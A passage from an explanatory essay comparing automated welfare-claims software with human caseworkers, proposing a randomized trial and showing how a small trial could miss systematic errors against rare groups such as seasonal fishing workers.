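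Accounts of the scandals also rarely compare the software with the human casework it replaced. The American figures on food aid and veterans' appeals suggest that this casework can be very slow and often wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when governments adopt AI too slowly, people turn to commercial chatbots for advice about welfare rules, and basic public functions may pass to less accountable private companies.

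A fair comparison would randomly assign claims to caseworkers, to software, or to caseworkers who use the software, and have independent examiners establish the facts of each claim. With 1,000 claims in each group, the agency would probably detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 6%. But it could miss an error that the software repeats for everyone in a small category of claimants, which is the kind that makes automation dangerous. If the software wrongly refuses every seasonal fishing worker, and they make up one claimant in 500, a group of 1,000 claims would include about two of them. The software could have the lowest error rate in the comparison and still wrongly refuse 2,000 such workers out of a million claimants, so the agency would also need to test unusual cases deliberately.
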